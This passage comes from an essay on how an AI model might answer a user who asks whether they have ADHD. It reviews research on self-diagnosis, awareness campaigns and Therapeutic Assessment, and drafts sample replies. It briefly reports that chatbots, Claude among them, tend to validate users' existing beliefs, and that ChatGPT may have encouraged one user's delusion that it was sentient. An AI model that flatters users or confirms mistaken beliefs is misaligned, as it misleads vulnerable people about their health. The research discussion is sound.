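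*Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm* (Sandra and Inzlicht, 2026) cites research in which people falsely told that they had tested positive for a genetic predisposition to depression remembered more severe symptoms. This is a particular problem for an assistant, which relies on what users remember. If it tells a user "this looks like ADHD" and then asks about their childhood, the label may affect the answer.

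People may also start to act in line with a label. Someone who decides that ordinary nerves are an anxiety disorder may avoid parties, get less practice talking to strangers and become more nervous. Sandra and Inzlicht connect this with the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. In experiments they review, people who had watched videos about the supposed dangers of wind turbines reported headaches and fatigue after hearing fake turbine noise.

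The evidence is weaker for mental disorders. Research has linked calling oneself depressed with poorer coping, but people with worse depression may be more likely to use the word. Experiments that widened people's idea of trauma, or presented anxiety as common, changed how participants labelled themselves without making them more anxious.

### A randomised trial of ADHD awareness

In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Inform and do no harm*, Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) recruited 215 people aged 18 to 25 in Toronto who had no psychiatric diagnosis. They randomly assigned each person to one of three workshops lasting about half an hour.

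The first was about ADHD. It covered symptoms and "hidden signs", showed a video of a well-known advocate describing her diagnosis, and ended with a writing exercise in which participants considered whether they might have ADHD. The second contained the same ADHD material but began with ten minutes on the nocebo effect, and in the writing exercise participants also considered what else could explain the symptoms. The third was about sleep and dreams.

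Participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows how many chose 3 or higher:

| Workshop | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD and the nocebo effect | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep and dreams | 29% | 27% | 30% |

One short workshop doubled the share of people who thought they might have ADHD, and most of the increase remained a week later. Material about the nocebo effect halved the initial rise, and after a week the group that received it no longer differed reliably from the sleep group.

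The change was less definite than the percentages suggest, because a 3 is the middle of the scale and some of the 58% had only stopped disagreeing. Sandra and colleagues call the new beliefs "false self-diagnosis", but no clinician assessed anyone. The researchers excluded people who scored 18 or more out of 24 on the six-question ASRS screener. The usual cut-off is 14, so a few participants may have had ADHD. However, people with more symptoms at the start were no more likely to become convinced they had ADHD, which counts against the idea that the workshop mainly helped people with ADHD recognise it.

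The workshop changed what participants believed about themselves, but a week later they didn't report more ADHD symptoms on the questionnaire, such as losing things or failing to finish tasks. A week may be too short for such changes. The researchers also didn't record whether anyone sought an assessment, which could help some people and waste others' time.

### Hacking's looping effect

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for the way a classification can change the people it describes, so that experts then have to revise it. Unlike planets, people can learn what others say about their kind and then act differently, accept the description or fight it. If enough of them change, the old description no longer fits.

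A self-fulfilling label can start a loop, because the behavior it encourages can change the category itself. Suppose adults who believe they have ADHD read that they can work only under pressure. Some stop trying to start early, and then describe their last-minute work online. Researchers and video makers come to treat last-minute work as typical of adult ADHD, and the next readers compare themselves with that description.

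Critics object that people aren't the only living things that change in response to how we classify them. Drugs chosen for a species of bacteria can make it resistant, although bacteria don't know what we call them. Critics also argue that a loop doesn't make a condition any less real. People with ADHD can change how they act after reading about it and still have had attention problems since childhood. The theory is also hard to test, since a category can change because doctors learned something new or because a different group of people sought help. The theory shows how a label could affect Dana, but it can't predict by how much or in which direction.

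### Haslam's concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam uses the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts of harm, such as trauma, bullying and mental disorder. Sandra and Inzlicht explain its two forms. In vertical creep, a concept comes to include milder cases, as when people count prolonged grief as depression. In horizontal creep, it comes to include different kinds of experience, as when people count emotional neglect as trauma.

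Mad in America's *Researchers Concerned About Rise in Psychiatric Self-Diagnosing* describes a study by Tse and Haslam in which people with broader ideas of mental disorder were more likely to diagnose themselves. The link remained after the researchers accounted for distress, impairment and knowledge of mental health. It isn't clear which leads to the other. A broader idea of mental disorder may give people more labels to apply to themselves, but someone who decides that they have ADHD may also then adopt a broader idea of what ADHD is.

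A wider definition can also correct one that was too narrow. DSM-5 raised the age limit for the first ADHD symptoms from 7 to 12. Someone whose problems first appeared at nine might call that an overdue correction. Calling it "creep" suggests that the earlier limit was right, which needs a separate argument.

The widening doesn't have to come from awareness campaigns. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which people judged whether dots were blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to count more of the other dots as blue. If something similar happens with mental disorders, people could apply the labels to milder problems as severe ones become less common.

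### The prevalence inflation hypothesis

About one in five children and young people in the UK now has a probable mental disorder, compared with roughly one in ten in the early 2000s, according to The Mental Elf's *Mental health awareness*. In 2023, Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed that efforts to raise awareness may be one reason for such increases. Under their prevalence inflation hypothesis, this happens in several steps:

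1. Campaigns teach people about mental disorders and their symptoms.
2. Some people recognise real problems they had overlooked, which is a benefit.
3. Others begin to see mild or passing distress as a disorder.
4. For some of these people, the label changes how they see themselves and what they do, for example by leading them to avoid stressful situations, and their symptoms get worse.
5. The higher reported rates prompt more campaigns.

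*The impact of mental health-related social media posts* (Winterburn, Cunningham-Rowe and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that support part of this. In the first, 271 young adults in the UK saw Instagram posts from either mental-health charities or cycling charities, and the second repeated this with 611. People who saw the mental-health posts reported slightly more anxiety, had a wider idea of what counts as a disorder, and rated themselves as more anxious in general. A few posts are unlikely to have changed a lasting tendency that quickly, so people had probably begun to describe themselves differently.

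Bonell, Rose‐Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding erroneous decisions*, argue that the evidence is weak and that people apply the hypothesis too widely. Much of the reported harm in schools came from lessons in mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, which don't aim to raise awareness of disorders. Some of it was also no more frequent than expected by chance, given the number of statistical tests. But they find the hypothesis plausible for awareness lessons, and cite two English school trials in which pupils who received such lessons had more emotional difficulties a year later. This concession carries some weight because Jess Deighton, who led the research on those lessons, co-wrote the paper.

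Andrews and Foulkes (2026) reply in *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions* that they proposed prevalence inflation as a hypothesis to test and never presented the mindfulness and therapy lessons as proof of it. They add that a worse score after a school programme may mean that pupils feel worse or only that they report their feelings differently. The same doubt applies to the English trials, so the fourth step remains the least certain.

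Pupils also had to attend these lessons whether or not they were worried. Dana already suspects ADHD and has asked about it, so an assistant wouldn't remove that suspicion by refusing to discuss it.

### What studies of TikTok and Reddit can show

Karasavva and colleagues examined the 100 most-viewed TikTok videos tagged #ADHD on one day in January 2023, excluding two that didn't discuss the symptoms or treatment of ADHD. The average video lasted 38 seconds and made three claims. Two clinical psychologists checked the claims about symptoms against DSM-5 and found that 48.7% described a symptom of ADHD. This count was generous because a claim passed if either psychologist accepted it. Of the claims that failed, 68.5% better described ordinary human experience, according to at least one of the psychologists. Only 1.4% of the videos mentioned that people without ADHD can have the same symptoms.

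The researchers then surveyed 843 students, deliberately including many who believed they had ADHD. On average, the students guessed that about a third of the population has the condition, roughly ten times the usual estimate for adults. Those who watched more ADHD videos guessed higher. The videos may have raised their estimates, but students who already think ADHD is common may also choose to watch more of them.

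All the students watched ten of the videos and rated their confidence before and after. The analysis covers the half who later chose to watch a psychologist's comments on the videos. Among students without ADHD, average confidence that they didn't have it fell from 5.15 to 4.77 on a seven-point scale after the videos, then rose to 5.06 after the psychologist's comments. Students who had diagnosed themselves became slightly more confident that they had it after the videos, and the psychologist's comments didn't change their minds. The study had no comparison group that watched something else, so repeated questions could have caused some of these small changes.

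Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking validation in the digital age*, a study led from Michigan State University, used language models to classify posts from Reddit's main ADHD forum between 2009 and 2023. They compared users who had diagnosed themselves with users who reported a clinical diagnosis:

| Share of users with at least one post that... | Self-diagnosed | Clinically diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
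| expressed a negative self-image | 69.8% | 37.2% |
| expressed internalised stigma, such as shame about ADHD | 74.0% | 44.0% |
| sought or reported confirmation from people they knew | 44.7% | 26.1% |
| expressed a positive self-image | 10.7% | 11.0% |

The figures don't establish that self-diagnosis harms people's self-image or that a clinical diagnosis repairs it. People may diagnose themselves because they already feel like failures, or they may post in despair before an assessment and about medication afterwards. A comparison made at one point in time can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time or, better, compare people who were randomly offered an assessment with people who weren't. The figures are also rough, because the paper gives inconsistent numbers of users and the classifier was wrong about negative self-image in about a fifth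 of its test posts.

The largest study covers more than 14 million posts and comments from 14 Reddit communities between 2015 and 2022. In *We analysed 14 million Reddit posts to reveal a striking shift*, Kang, Conway and Haslam of the University of Melbourne report that depression and anxiety were the most prominent topics at the start, but ADHD and autism had replaced them by the end. They measured what people talked about, not how many had each condition or were right about having it. They suggest that the change could help some people recognise ADHD or autism correctly and lead others to mistake anxiety or low mood for one of these conditions. The data end in the year ChatGPT was released, so they can't show what effect AI assistants have had.

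### Autistic users and ChatGPT

In the posts that Ma and colleagues collected, ChatGPT often helped autistic people feel understood. Some said it thinks the way they do, and one called it "the earnest little autistic brother". Users gave it examples of their behaviour, such as a fascination with train serial numbers or a need to rehearse meetings, and asked it to compare them with diagnostic criteria. Ma and colleagues argue that this let people avoid the disbelief and late diagnosis they often meet in clinics. Others valued being able to ask as many questions as they liked without annoying anyone.

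Some of the same uses also had drawbacks. One person found ChatGPT so helpful for emails that they could no longer send one without it, and described the result as "the ultimate masking". ChatGPT made it easier to deal with other people, but the person felt that an algorithm was doing it for them. In a more serious case, someone wrote that their autistic ex-husband believed ChatGPT had become sentient and created a soul he needed to join. The writer suspected that ChatGPT's replies had encouraged him, but nobody else had seen the conversation.

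Ma and colleagues suggest that autistic users may be unable to tell emotional support from confirmation of facts. The posts they studied can't establish that, because the study had no comparison group of users who weren't autistic. The posts also don't show whether the people who identified themselves as autistic would meet the diagnostic criteria. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude tends to validate what users already believe in ordinary conversations, which suggests that the problem is much more general.

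Ma and colleagues also draw on an idea from Meryl Alper and colleagues, who studied autism videos on TikTok before chatbots became popular. Alper's team coined the term "platformed diagnosis" for the way an app's recommendations and a person's search for a diagnosis shape each other. When someone watches a video about autism to the end, the app shows them more. They recognise themselves in some of these and keep watching. The app selects videos based only on what holds their attention, but as the videos multiply, they can start to look like evidence that the app has detected something about the viewer.

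This process can also help people make sense of their past, and a person who reaches the label this way may be right. But the number of videos they have watched isn't evidence either way. Some of the many ADHD videos Dana has watched probably appeared because Dana had watched earlier ones.

### How an assistant's portrait differs from a video or a quiz

Unlike a video or a quiz, which gives many people the same description, an assistant can describe a particular user, describe them again a week later and remember what it said. All three differences could make its description more influential.

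**An assistant's reply is personal.** *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts* (Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed experiments and found that the effects of awareness materials can depend on whether people receive personalised information about their own symptoms. The effects can also depend on how stable people's view of themselves is, so a portrait may affect a user more if they are unsure of who they are. Zhang and colleagues suggest that media influence self-image less than friends and family do, partly because media give no personal feedback. An assistant does give personal feedback, but it can also mention Dana's good school reports and lack of sleep, which a video about ADHD can't do.

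Sandra and Inzlicht argue that repetition can strengthen a negative expectation, though they acknowledge that the long-term studies they cite didn't test this explanation. Each reminder that Dana "struggles with attention" might strengthen the belief a little, even if Dana would have dismissed the first one.

**The assistant may remember the label.** Dana can close a quiz and forget the result, but if an assistant saves "probably has ADHD" and mentions it again in March, Dana may mistake the repeated guess for a second opinion.

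None of the experiments on awareness materials described here compared an assistant's portrait with a video or a quiz, or followed people for months after they received one. Sandra and colleagues name chatbots as a subject for future research. The closest experiments show that people readily believe invented predictions about themselves when they think an AI made them, and that a flattering chatbot can raise users' opinion of themselves. These results make it plausible that a portrait has a strong effect, but they don't show that it changes how someone lives.

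### What Dana could gain or lose

The value of a yes or a no depends partly on whether it is right, which the assistant can't know.

| Answer | What Dana could gain | What Dana could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and it is right | An explanation other than laziness, and a reason to seek assessment and treatment | Confidence that things can improve, if the answer makes ADHD sound fixed |
| Yes, but it is wrong | Relief for a while, and company online | Time that could have gone into sleep, anxiety or the job itself |
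| No, and it is right | A reason to look at sleep and routine first | An explanation that had felt like a relief |
| No, but it is wrong | Perhaps better sleep, which would help anyway | An assessment Dana needed, and trust in their own experience |
| "I can't tell" | Freedom to consider several explanations, and a reason to see a doctor | Immediate relief, and perhaps patience |

People can get some of the benefits of a label without having one. Dana can break a report into short steps, ask a colleague to check progress on Fridays and stop blaming the missed deadlines on laziness without knowing whether ADHD is the cause. But medication requires a clinician's diagnosis, formal adjustments at work may require one too, and a group for adults with ADHD may be less comforting to someone who isn't sure they have it.

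Saying "I can't tell" also carries a risk. Dana may conclude that the assistant, like other people, doesn't believe there is a problem, and go back to the videos or ask other assistants until one says yes. This is less likely if the assistant makes clear that it takes the missed deadlines seriously and is unsure only about their cause.

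## Choosing how far to interpret, and writing the reply

An accurate reply can do harm if it leaves Dana feeling disbelieved, and so can a warm reply that confirms a mistake. Mirroring, independent assessment and declining each avoid some of these failures and risk others. Collaborative assessment is meant to keep the strengths of all three, and psychologists have practised a version of it for decades.

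### Mirroring and the user's authority

The case for mirroring goes back to Carl Rogers, the psychologist who developed client-centred therapy in the mid-twentieth century. Rogers thought that people can usually work out their own difficulties if a therapist listens with empathy and accepts them without judgement. The therapist mostly reflects back what the client says and lets the client decide what it means. Dana will have to live with whatever explanation comes out of the conversation, which is a good reason to let Dana choose it.

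Some users want to talk about how they feel without being given a solution. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 adults in Britain who had diagnosed conditions such as depression or anxiety and used chatbots for support. Several told a chatbot things they had kept from therapists, friends or family, because they didn't expect it to judge them or didn't want to burden anyone. One woman talked through her feelings and symptoms with ChatGPT after giving birth, "almost not to receive a fix or a solution".

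Her example also shows the danger of only reflecting a user's words. Low mood after a birth can be postnatal depression, which doctors can treat, and an assistant that only mirrored a new mother's words would never suggest seeing one. Mirroring can also make a mistaken idea seem confirmed, because someone who thinks an assistant understands them may take their own idea, rephrased, for a second opinion. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a Rogerian therapist, and was disturbed when users believed it really understood them.

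Motivational interviewing, a later method based on Rogers's principles, goes further than reflection. The counsellor helps clients weigh reasons for and against a change and notice where their lives differ from what they want. *Unresolved Questions Concerning the Effectiveness of Psychological Assessment as a Therapeutic Intervention* (Lilienfeld, Garb and Wood, 2011) describes an early trial in which 42 drinkers took medical and psychological tests. A week later, one group discussed the results with an empathic, client-centred counsellor, another had a counsellor who confronted them with the evidence of their drinking problem, and a third had to wait. Both groups that got their results drank less than the one that waited, but after a year the confronted group was doing worse than the client-centred one.

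The client-centred group heard its test results too, so the trial supports a respectful manner but not keeping information back, although people sometimes cite such results in favour of mirroring. The trial also had only 14 people in each group. Later research on motivational interviewing is mixed. *Results of a randomized controlled superiority trial* (Hovmand, Reinholt and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which patients with mental disorders attended more of their treatment after motivational interviewing but weren't reliably more motivated.

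### What a candid opinion can add

Dana is an adult who asked a direct question and can reasonably expect a direct answer. A good friend who knew how little Dana slept would mention it. An outside view can also catch what others have missed. In their trial, Hovmand and colleagues offered further structured interviews to 21 patients whom Danish clinics had already diagnosed, and three of them ended up with a different diagnosis.

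Those patients spent an average of six hours with the clinician, though. An assistant's opinion of Dana would rest on a few sentences, and models are unreliable at inferring traits or disorders from so little. A confident tone hides this difference in evidence. An early verdict can also leave the assistant with less information. *Optimizing single-session CBT delivery in an 8-session longitudinal therapeutic assessment* argues that clients who feel misunderstood during an assessment may play down or withhold their symptoms. If the assistant opens with "this isn't ADHD", Dana has less reason to mention a childhood problem that might have changed its view.

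Even accurate information may not help much by itself. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe an experiment with 134 patients who had filled in the MMPI-2, a long questionnaire about personality and psychological problems. A randomly chosen half of the therapists saw the results, but their patients did no better than the others. Therapists learn a lot about patients in other ways, so a user with no therapist might still gain something from a correct description. But a designer can't assume that a correct description of Dana would get the next report in on time.

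### The price of declining

The best argument for giving no view at all is the number of people an assistant could mislead. A psychologist who over-diagnoses may mislead hundreds of patients over a career, but an assistant with the same habit misleads people wherever they use it, and nobody sees enough of the conversations to notice. Professional advice also favours caution. In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned that chatbots and wellness apps lack the evidence and regulation needed to ensure users' safety, and advised people not to use them as a substitute for a qualified professional.

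Declining mainly hurts people who can't get to a professional. One woman whom Purohit and Heuer interviewed turned to AI during a family conflict because she faced a wait of four months or more for support. Another said she could pay and wait about two weeks, or wait much longer for the National Health Service. The participants wanted stronger safeguards, "not bans". Many already set limits, using a chatbot for everyday worries but wanting a person if they were suicidal. A referral can also help. One participant said that when she felt very low, ChatGPT told her to call her doctor, and that this helped.

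These interviews are limited evidence against declining to answer. Everyone in them already used chatbots for support and had a diagnosis, so they don't show how a refusal would affect Dana, who has no diagnosis. The researchers also left out people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, for whom a wrong answer could be especially harmful. Several participants liked being able to steer the conversation, but Purohit and Heuer call this an "illusion of control", because someone in distress may steer away from what would help, or analyse the same thoughts endlessly.

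A designer can have the assistant discuss a user's question without giving a verdict. For example, the assistant can decline to say whether Dana has ADHD and still help Dana write to a doctor and work on the next deadline.

### Finn's Therapeutic Assessment

In the late 1980s Stephen Finn, a psychologist in Austin, Texas, began to develop what he later called Therapeutic Assessment. Finn and Tonsager (1997), in *Information-Gathering and Therapeutic Models of Assessment*, contrast it with traditional testing, in which psychologists collect data to help them make decisions about a client. In Finn's model, the main purpose of the assessment is to help the client change. Thomas and Finn (2023), in *Therapeutic assessment*, describe six steps:

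1. The client and the assessor turn the client's worries into questions, such as "Why is anger so hard for me?" or "Do I have ADHD?" The assessor also asks what the client already knows about the answers.
2. The client takes standard tests that bear on these questions, and they discuss the client's responses.
3. The assessor tries to bring on the problem during a session, so that both can see what sets it off and what makes it stop.
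4. The assessor sums up the results, and the client says whether they fit.
5. The assessor writes the client a letter that answers the questions without jargon.
6. They meet again later to deal with whatever is still unclear.

A depressed man in his twenties, whom Thomas and Finn call David, asked, "Is my brain damaged?" In the third step, Thomas read him strings of numbers to repeat, and he managed up to nine digits. After she had him describe a time when his boss had told him off, he managed only six. Once she had helped him see the incident more kindly, he managed nine again. The test couldn't rule out brain damage by itself, and this is a single case that two advocates of the method chose to publish. But David had seen his memory get worse when he felt ashamed and then recover, which probably convinced him more than reassurance would have.

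According to *Could the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview Hold Therapeutic Potential*, Finn and his colleagues also found that feedback had the most impact when they began with results close to the client's own view, moved on to results that differed somewhat, and ended with those that contradicted it. The idea is that people accept new information more readily if they can connect it with something they already believe.

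For Dana, the assistant could start by agreeing that two years of missed deadlines are a real problem. It could then say that a positive screener doesn't establish a diagnosis, and that the lost routine and short nights might explain most of the trouble. All three points belong in the same short reply. A clinician has several sessions to make them, but a chat user can leave at any moment, and an assistant that tends to agree with people may never get past the first point.

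In collaborative assessment, clients are also supposed to correct the assessor. *A Systematic Research Review of Collaborative Assessment Methods*, by Aschieri, van Emmerik and colleagues, includes excerpts from the assessment of a 28-year-old man referred to as Ain. When the assessor suggested that he needed more support than he got, Ain gave the kind of answer the method needs: "Well, it depends, I am a very independent person." Elsewhere in the excerpts he mostly agrees, often after the assessor has asked whether an interpretation fits his experience. Forer's students would have agreed too, so agreement is weak evidence that an interpretation is right.

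### How good the evidence is

*Meta-Analysis of Psychological Assessment as a Therapeutic Intervention* (Poston and Hanson, 2010) combined 17 studies with 1,496 participants. It measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The overall effect was 0.42, which means the average person in the assessment groups did better than about 66% of people in the comparison groups. The effect was 1.12 for the treatment process, such as how well client and therapist worked together, and 0.37 for outcomes such as symptoms and self-esteem.

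The 0.42 figure covers more than Finn's method. Poston and Hanson included any study in which people took a formal test and got feedback, so career counselling and advice on drinking count too, and some participants weren't clients. Lilienfeld and colleagues objected that some studies mixed assessment with other treatment and that the meta-analysis left out 17 nonsignificant results. Poston and Hanson then dropped three studies and reanalysed the other 14, which lowered the figure only slightly, to 0.40.

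For a designer, the most useful comparison is between discussing results with people and simply telling them, since that is roughly the difference between a collaborative and an independent assessment. Thomas and Finn say research has shown that discussion is the best way, citing one 1997 study of 26 clients. Poston and Hanson give that study's effect as 1.39, but they averaged only two of its seven results. Including the five that Lilienfeld and colleagues list as missing lowers the average to about 0.7. A later study of 46 people who weren't clients found small differences between the two styles, in opposite directions for different kinds of feedback. The claim that discussion works better is plausible, but the evidence is weak.

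Clients might also benefit from inaccurate feedback. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe an experiment with 48 women who were afraid of snakes. Some had only the standard treatment, while others also got a personality description that said they had the inner resources to change. The description was supposedly based on a questionnaire, but every woman in that group got the same one. On a test of behavior around a snake, they improved more than the women who had only the treatment, with an effect size of 0.55. None of the studies in the meta-analysis ruled out this kind of Barnum effect. An invented portrait might be enough to encourage Dana, but Dana may base treatment decisions on the answer, and an encouraging error could be harmful.

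Later research suggests that patients like collaborative assessment but that it relieves their symptoms only slightly. Aschieri and colleagues combined ten studies with 444 adult patients, who had an average of 2.7 sessions. The effect sizes were 0.59 for the treatment process, 0.42 for personal growth and 0.19 for symptoms. On one questionnaire used in this field, clients report whether they agree with statements such as "The assessment captured the 'real' me". People might also agree with that statement after reading a good horoscope.

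Individual trials show the same pattern. De Saeger, Kamphuis and colleagues (2014), in *Therapeutic assessment promotes treatment readiness but does not affect symptom change*, gave 74 patients with personality disorders four sessions of either Therapeutic Assessment or a goal-focused preparation for treatment. Therapeutic Assessment left patients more satisfied and more hopeful about treatment, but their symptoms were no different from the other group's. In Hovmand and colleagues' trial of 42 patients, a shorter version improved only satisfaction. The comparison group received nothing further while it waited, so greater satisfaction after six hours of a clinician's attention is to be expected.

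*Collaborative assessment as an intervention in the treatment of mental illness* (Hovmand, Gryesten and colleagues, 2024) is the most sceptical review. It included only randomised trials with adult outpatients who had a psychiatric diagnosis, and found two. One was the trial with 74 patients, and the other had 16, of whom seven completed it. The review rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and found no support for a clinical effect, but with so little data it could easily have missed a real one.

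### What doesn't carry over to a chat

None of these studies tested an AI assistant. David took six tests over 12 hours, and his assessors could compare his scores with other people's, while Dana's assistant has the result of one six-question screener. It also can't see Dana's face when a suggestion hurts, and it has no colleague to ask for a second opinion. Nobody would contact the assistant if Dana went into hospital, whereas David's parents contacted Finn and Thomas when he was hospitalized some months after the assessment, and they offered to help him return to his therapist.

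The third step carries over in a weaker form. An assistant can't reliably test Dana's memory, because Dana could write the numbers down, but it can suggest an experiment, such as asking a colleague to check progress every Friday for a month and seeing whether the reports get finished. Dana would learn something useful about how to work, though the result wouldn't settle whether Dana has ADHD.

The missing tests may matter less than they seem to. Aschieri and colleagues summarise a 2021 meta-analysis in which longer and more complete versions of Therapeutic Assessment weren't substantially more effective. The meta-analysts suggested that respect, collaboration and empathy might matter most. An assistant can be polite and invite corrections, but nobody knows whether this has the same effect coming from a program.

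Collaboration also lets users steer the interpretation, which is a worse problem in a chat. Aschieri and colleagues warn that in court-ordered assessments people may deliberately influence how the assessor reads their results. A user who wants extra time in exams or a prescription for stimulants has a similar motive, and one who only hopes for a yes may do the same without realising it. A psychologist can point to the test scores, but an assistant has little evidence of that kind. It should therefore change its interpretation if the user adds a fact, and keep it if the user only repeats the conclusion more firmly.

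The trials therefore give only weak support for answering Dana collaboratively. The better argument is that Dana has facts the assistant lacks. If the assistant shows its reasoning, Dana can supply the missing facts and see where the reasoning went wrong.

### A procedure for the reply

A designer can turn this into six steps. A good first reply often covers most of them.

1. Find out what the answer is for. Dana may want to meet deadlines, decide whether to book an assessment, or stop feeling lazy. The assistant should ask if the purpose isn't clear and would change the reply.
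2. Check for urgent signs. These include thoughts of suicide, hearing voices, and days of high energy on almost no sleep. Confusion that began suddenly or after a blow to the head needs a doctor the same day. If the message contains any such sign, the assistant should deal with it first and leave the personality question for later.
3. Separate what the user said from what the assistant infers. "You sleep five to six hours" is Dana's statement. "You're too tired to concentrate" is an inference, and the wording should show it.
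4. Offer at least two explanations, including one that involves no disorder. Each should lead to different expectations, or the user has no way to choose between them.
5. Say how confident the assistant is and what would change its view. For example, "I lean slightly towards this, unless you had the same trouble at school" gives the user something to answer.
6. Suggest a next step that makes sense whichever explanation is right, such as keeping a record of sleep and missed deadlines for two weeks and showing it to a doctor.

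The second step needs some judgement, because asking everyone about suicide would be tiresome for someone who wanted a few lines about their personality. Dana has mentioned anxiety and short nights, so it is natural to ask how bad the anxiety gets. If Dana slept three hours and felt wonderful, the short nights would be concerning in themselves.

Following six steps can also make a reply very long. Purohit and Heuer's interview participants often found long blocks of text overwhelming, especially if they had anxiety or ADHD. They suggested shorter replies and more structured questions. One complained that a doctor would start with a questionnaire, whereas ChatGPT "just goes in kind of blind".

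### Three replies to Dana

A mirroring reply might read:

> You want to know what you're like and whether ADHD explains the missed deadlines. Your screener was positive, and you've watched many ADHD videos. Your school reports were good, and the trouble started with the remote job. You've become anxious lately, and you sleep five to six hours a night. Which of these matters most to you?

The reply puts facts for and against ADHD side by side and leaves Dana to weigh them. It keeps Dana's word "anxious" rather than changing it to "anxiety disorder". The first sentence still contains an inference, because Dana never said the ADHD question was about the deadlines. The reply also answers neither of Dana's questions, which would be frustrating if Dana had hoped for more than a summary.

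An independent assessment might read:

> I don't think ADHD is the main problem. You did well at school, this began when you started working remotely, and you're short of sleep. I'd start with your routine and your sleep. I know little about your childhood, so I could be wrong, and two years of this is reason enough to see a doctor. As for your personality, you seem to do better with structure than without it.

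This reply is quick to read and gives Dana something to act on. It also includes what could make it wrong and still recommends seeing a doctor, which limits the harm if it is wrong. But the first sentence goes further than the evidence supports, and Dana may remember only that sentence. Some developers' rules would forbid it. The remark about personality sounds perceptive but would fit most people, so a designer should cut it.

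A collaborative reply might read:

> Two years of missed deadlines must be wearing, and they're a good enough reason to see a doctor. Your screener result makes ADHD possible, though many people who screen positive turn out not to have it. I can think of two explanations that fit. You may have had trouble concentrating for years, and an office routine helped you manage it. Or losing that routine and sleeping five to six hours a night could be enough to cause this. I lean slightly towards the second because of your school reports. Did you also struggle with long, dull tasks in earlier jobs? If so, I'd take the first more seriously. It would also help to know how bad the anxiety gets, and whether you mainly want to fix the deadlines or find out about ADHD. You'd learn more about your personality from a Big Five questionnaire than from my guesses, and I can go through the results with you.

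| Words in the reply | Choice behind them |
|---|---|
| "must be wearing" | Starts with what Dana already knows, and agrees about the trouble without agreeing about its cause |
| "many people with a positive result turn out not to have it" | Brings in the less welcome point once Dana knows the assistant takes the problem seriously |
| "two explanations that fit what you've told me" | Marks both as inferences, and includes one without a disorder |
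| "lean slightly", "if you also struggled" | States the confidence and names a fact that would change it |
| "how bad does the anxiety get?" | Checks whether anything is urgent |
| "whether you mainly want to fix the deadlines" | Asks what the answer is for |
| "more than I could guess from this" | Declines to guess at traits, and offers something better |

The collaborative reply is more than twice as long as either of the others and asks three questions, so some users will find it evasive. A designer could move the personality part to a later message. Under the strictest rules, even slightly favoring one explanation may be too much, and the assistant would have to give both without choosing.

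### Users who aren't like Dana

Suppose someone writes, "Why do I start ten projects and finish none?" and mentions no condition. The assistant can ask which projects did get finished and what was different about them. It shouldn't bring up ADHD, because the question has many ordinary answers and the rest of the conversation could end up being about ADHD. But some people have a treatable condition they've never heard of, so the assistant can let the user choose: "There are everyday reasons for this, and some that a doctor would look into. Would you like to go through both?" If the user has lost a job or failed to finish a degree because of the problem, the assistant should recommend a doctor without waiting to be asked, and can do so without naming a condition.

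A 15-year-old who asks Dana's question needs a shorter reply and, usually, an adult. Parents can often remember what the child was like at seven, and *Therapeutic Assessment with Adolescents and Their Parents* describes a version of Finn's method that includes them. Starting that conversation may be the hardest part. In *Positive events in psychotherapy*, five young clients said they enjoyed discussing their test results with their therapists, and one said the tests helped because speaking directly was difficult. An assistant can help in a similar way by asking, "Would it be easier to show your mum or dad a few lines about this? I can help you write them." If home isn't safe, a school counsellor or doctor is a better choice. The assistant should also describe what the teenager does now rather than what kind of person they are, since much of that may still change.

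The assistant has no reason to question a diagnosis the user already has. Someone who writes "I was diagnosed with ADHD at 24, and this spring I've started missing deadlines" wants help with the deadlines. But this person had ADHD last year too, so it doesn't by itself explain why things got worse this spring. The assistant should ask what changed, including sleep, workload and medication. If the user doubts the diagnosis, the assistant can take the doubt seriously, since clinicians sometimes revise their conclusions. It can help the user make a list of what doesn't fit and take it to the clinician, and it should advise against stopping any medication before then.

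Some people only want a light personality sketch, perhaps for a profile or for fun. They don't need two explanations and a referral. The same care about evidence still makes for a better sketch, because particular details are more entertaining than general praise. For a user who has mentioned a few habits, the assistant might write:

> You pack for holidays at midnight, and you know every dog on your street by name. You'd rather read a favourite series a fourth time than start a new one. I'm guessing you like company in small doses, preferably with a dog.

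Only the last sentence is a guess, and it is labelled as one. If the user then asks whether all that rereading could be a sign of autism, the request is no longer light, and the assistant should go back to the procedure.

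## Testing an assistant's behaviour

An assistant may follow the six-step procedure with Dana and ignore it with the next user, so designers need many test cases to estimate how often it fails, and a clear rule for what counts as a failure. Published tests mostly cover emotional support and emergencies. Designers can borrow their methods, but will learn little from the results about how an assistant answers "What is my personality?" or "Do I have ADHD?"

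### What existing tests measure

*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models as therapists for 50 simulated patients. Another model played the patients, using a written life history and symptoms for each. After 20 turns, a third model scored the conversation from 1 to 6 on five scales, such as clinical competence and the relationship with the patient. Average scores ranged from 2.16 for the small open model Qwen3-4B to 3.83 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scores were lower when conversations ran to 40 turns and when patients had severe symptoms. The models were instructed to act as therapists and given background on each patient, which an ordinary assistant doesn't get.

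Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, tested the graders as well as the replies. They collected 10,000 counselling exchanges, each with one question and one answer, and had nine models answer the same questions. For 1,000 of the questions, three experts with psychiatric training and four model judges rated all ten answers on seven qualities, including guidance, empathy and safety. The collection, MentalBench-100k, is separate from *MentalBench*, the test by Song and colleagues that uses artificial patients.

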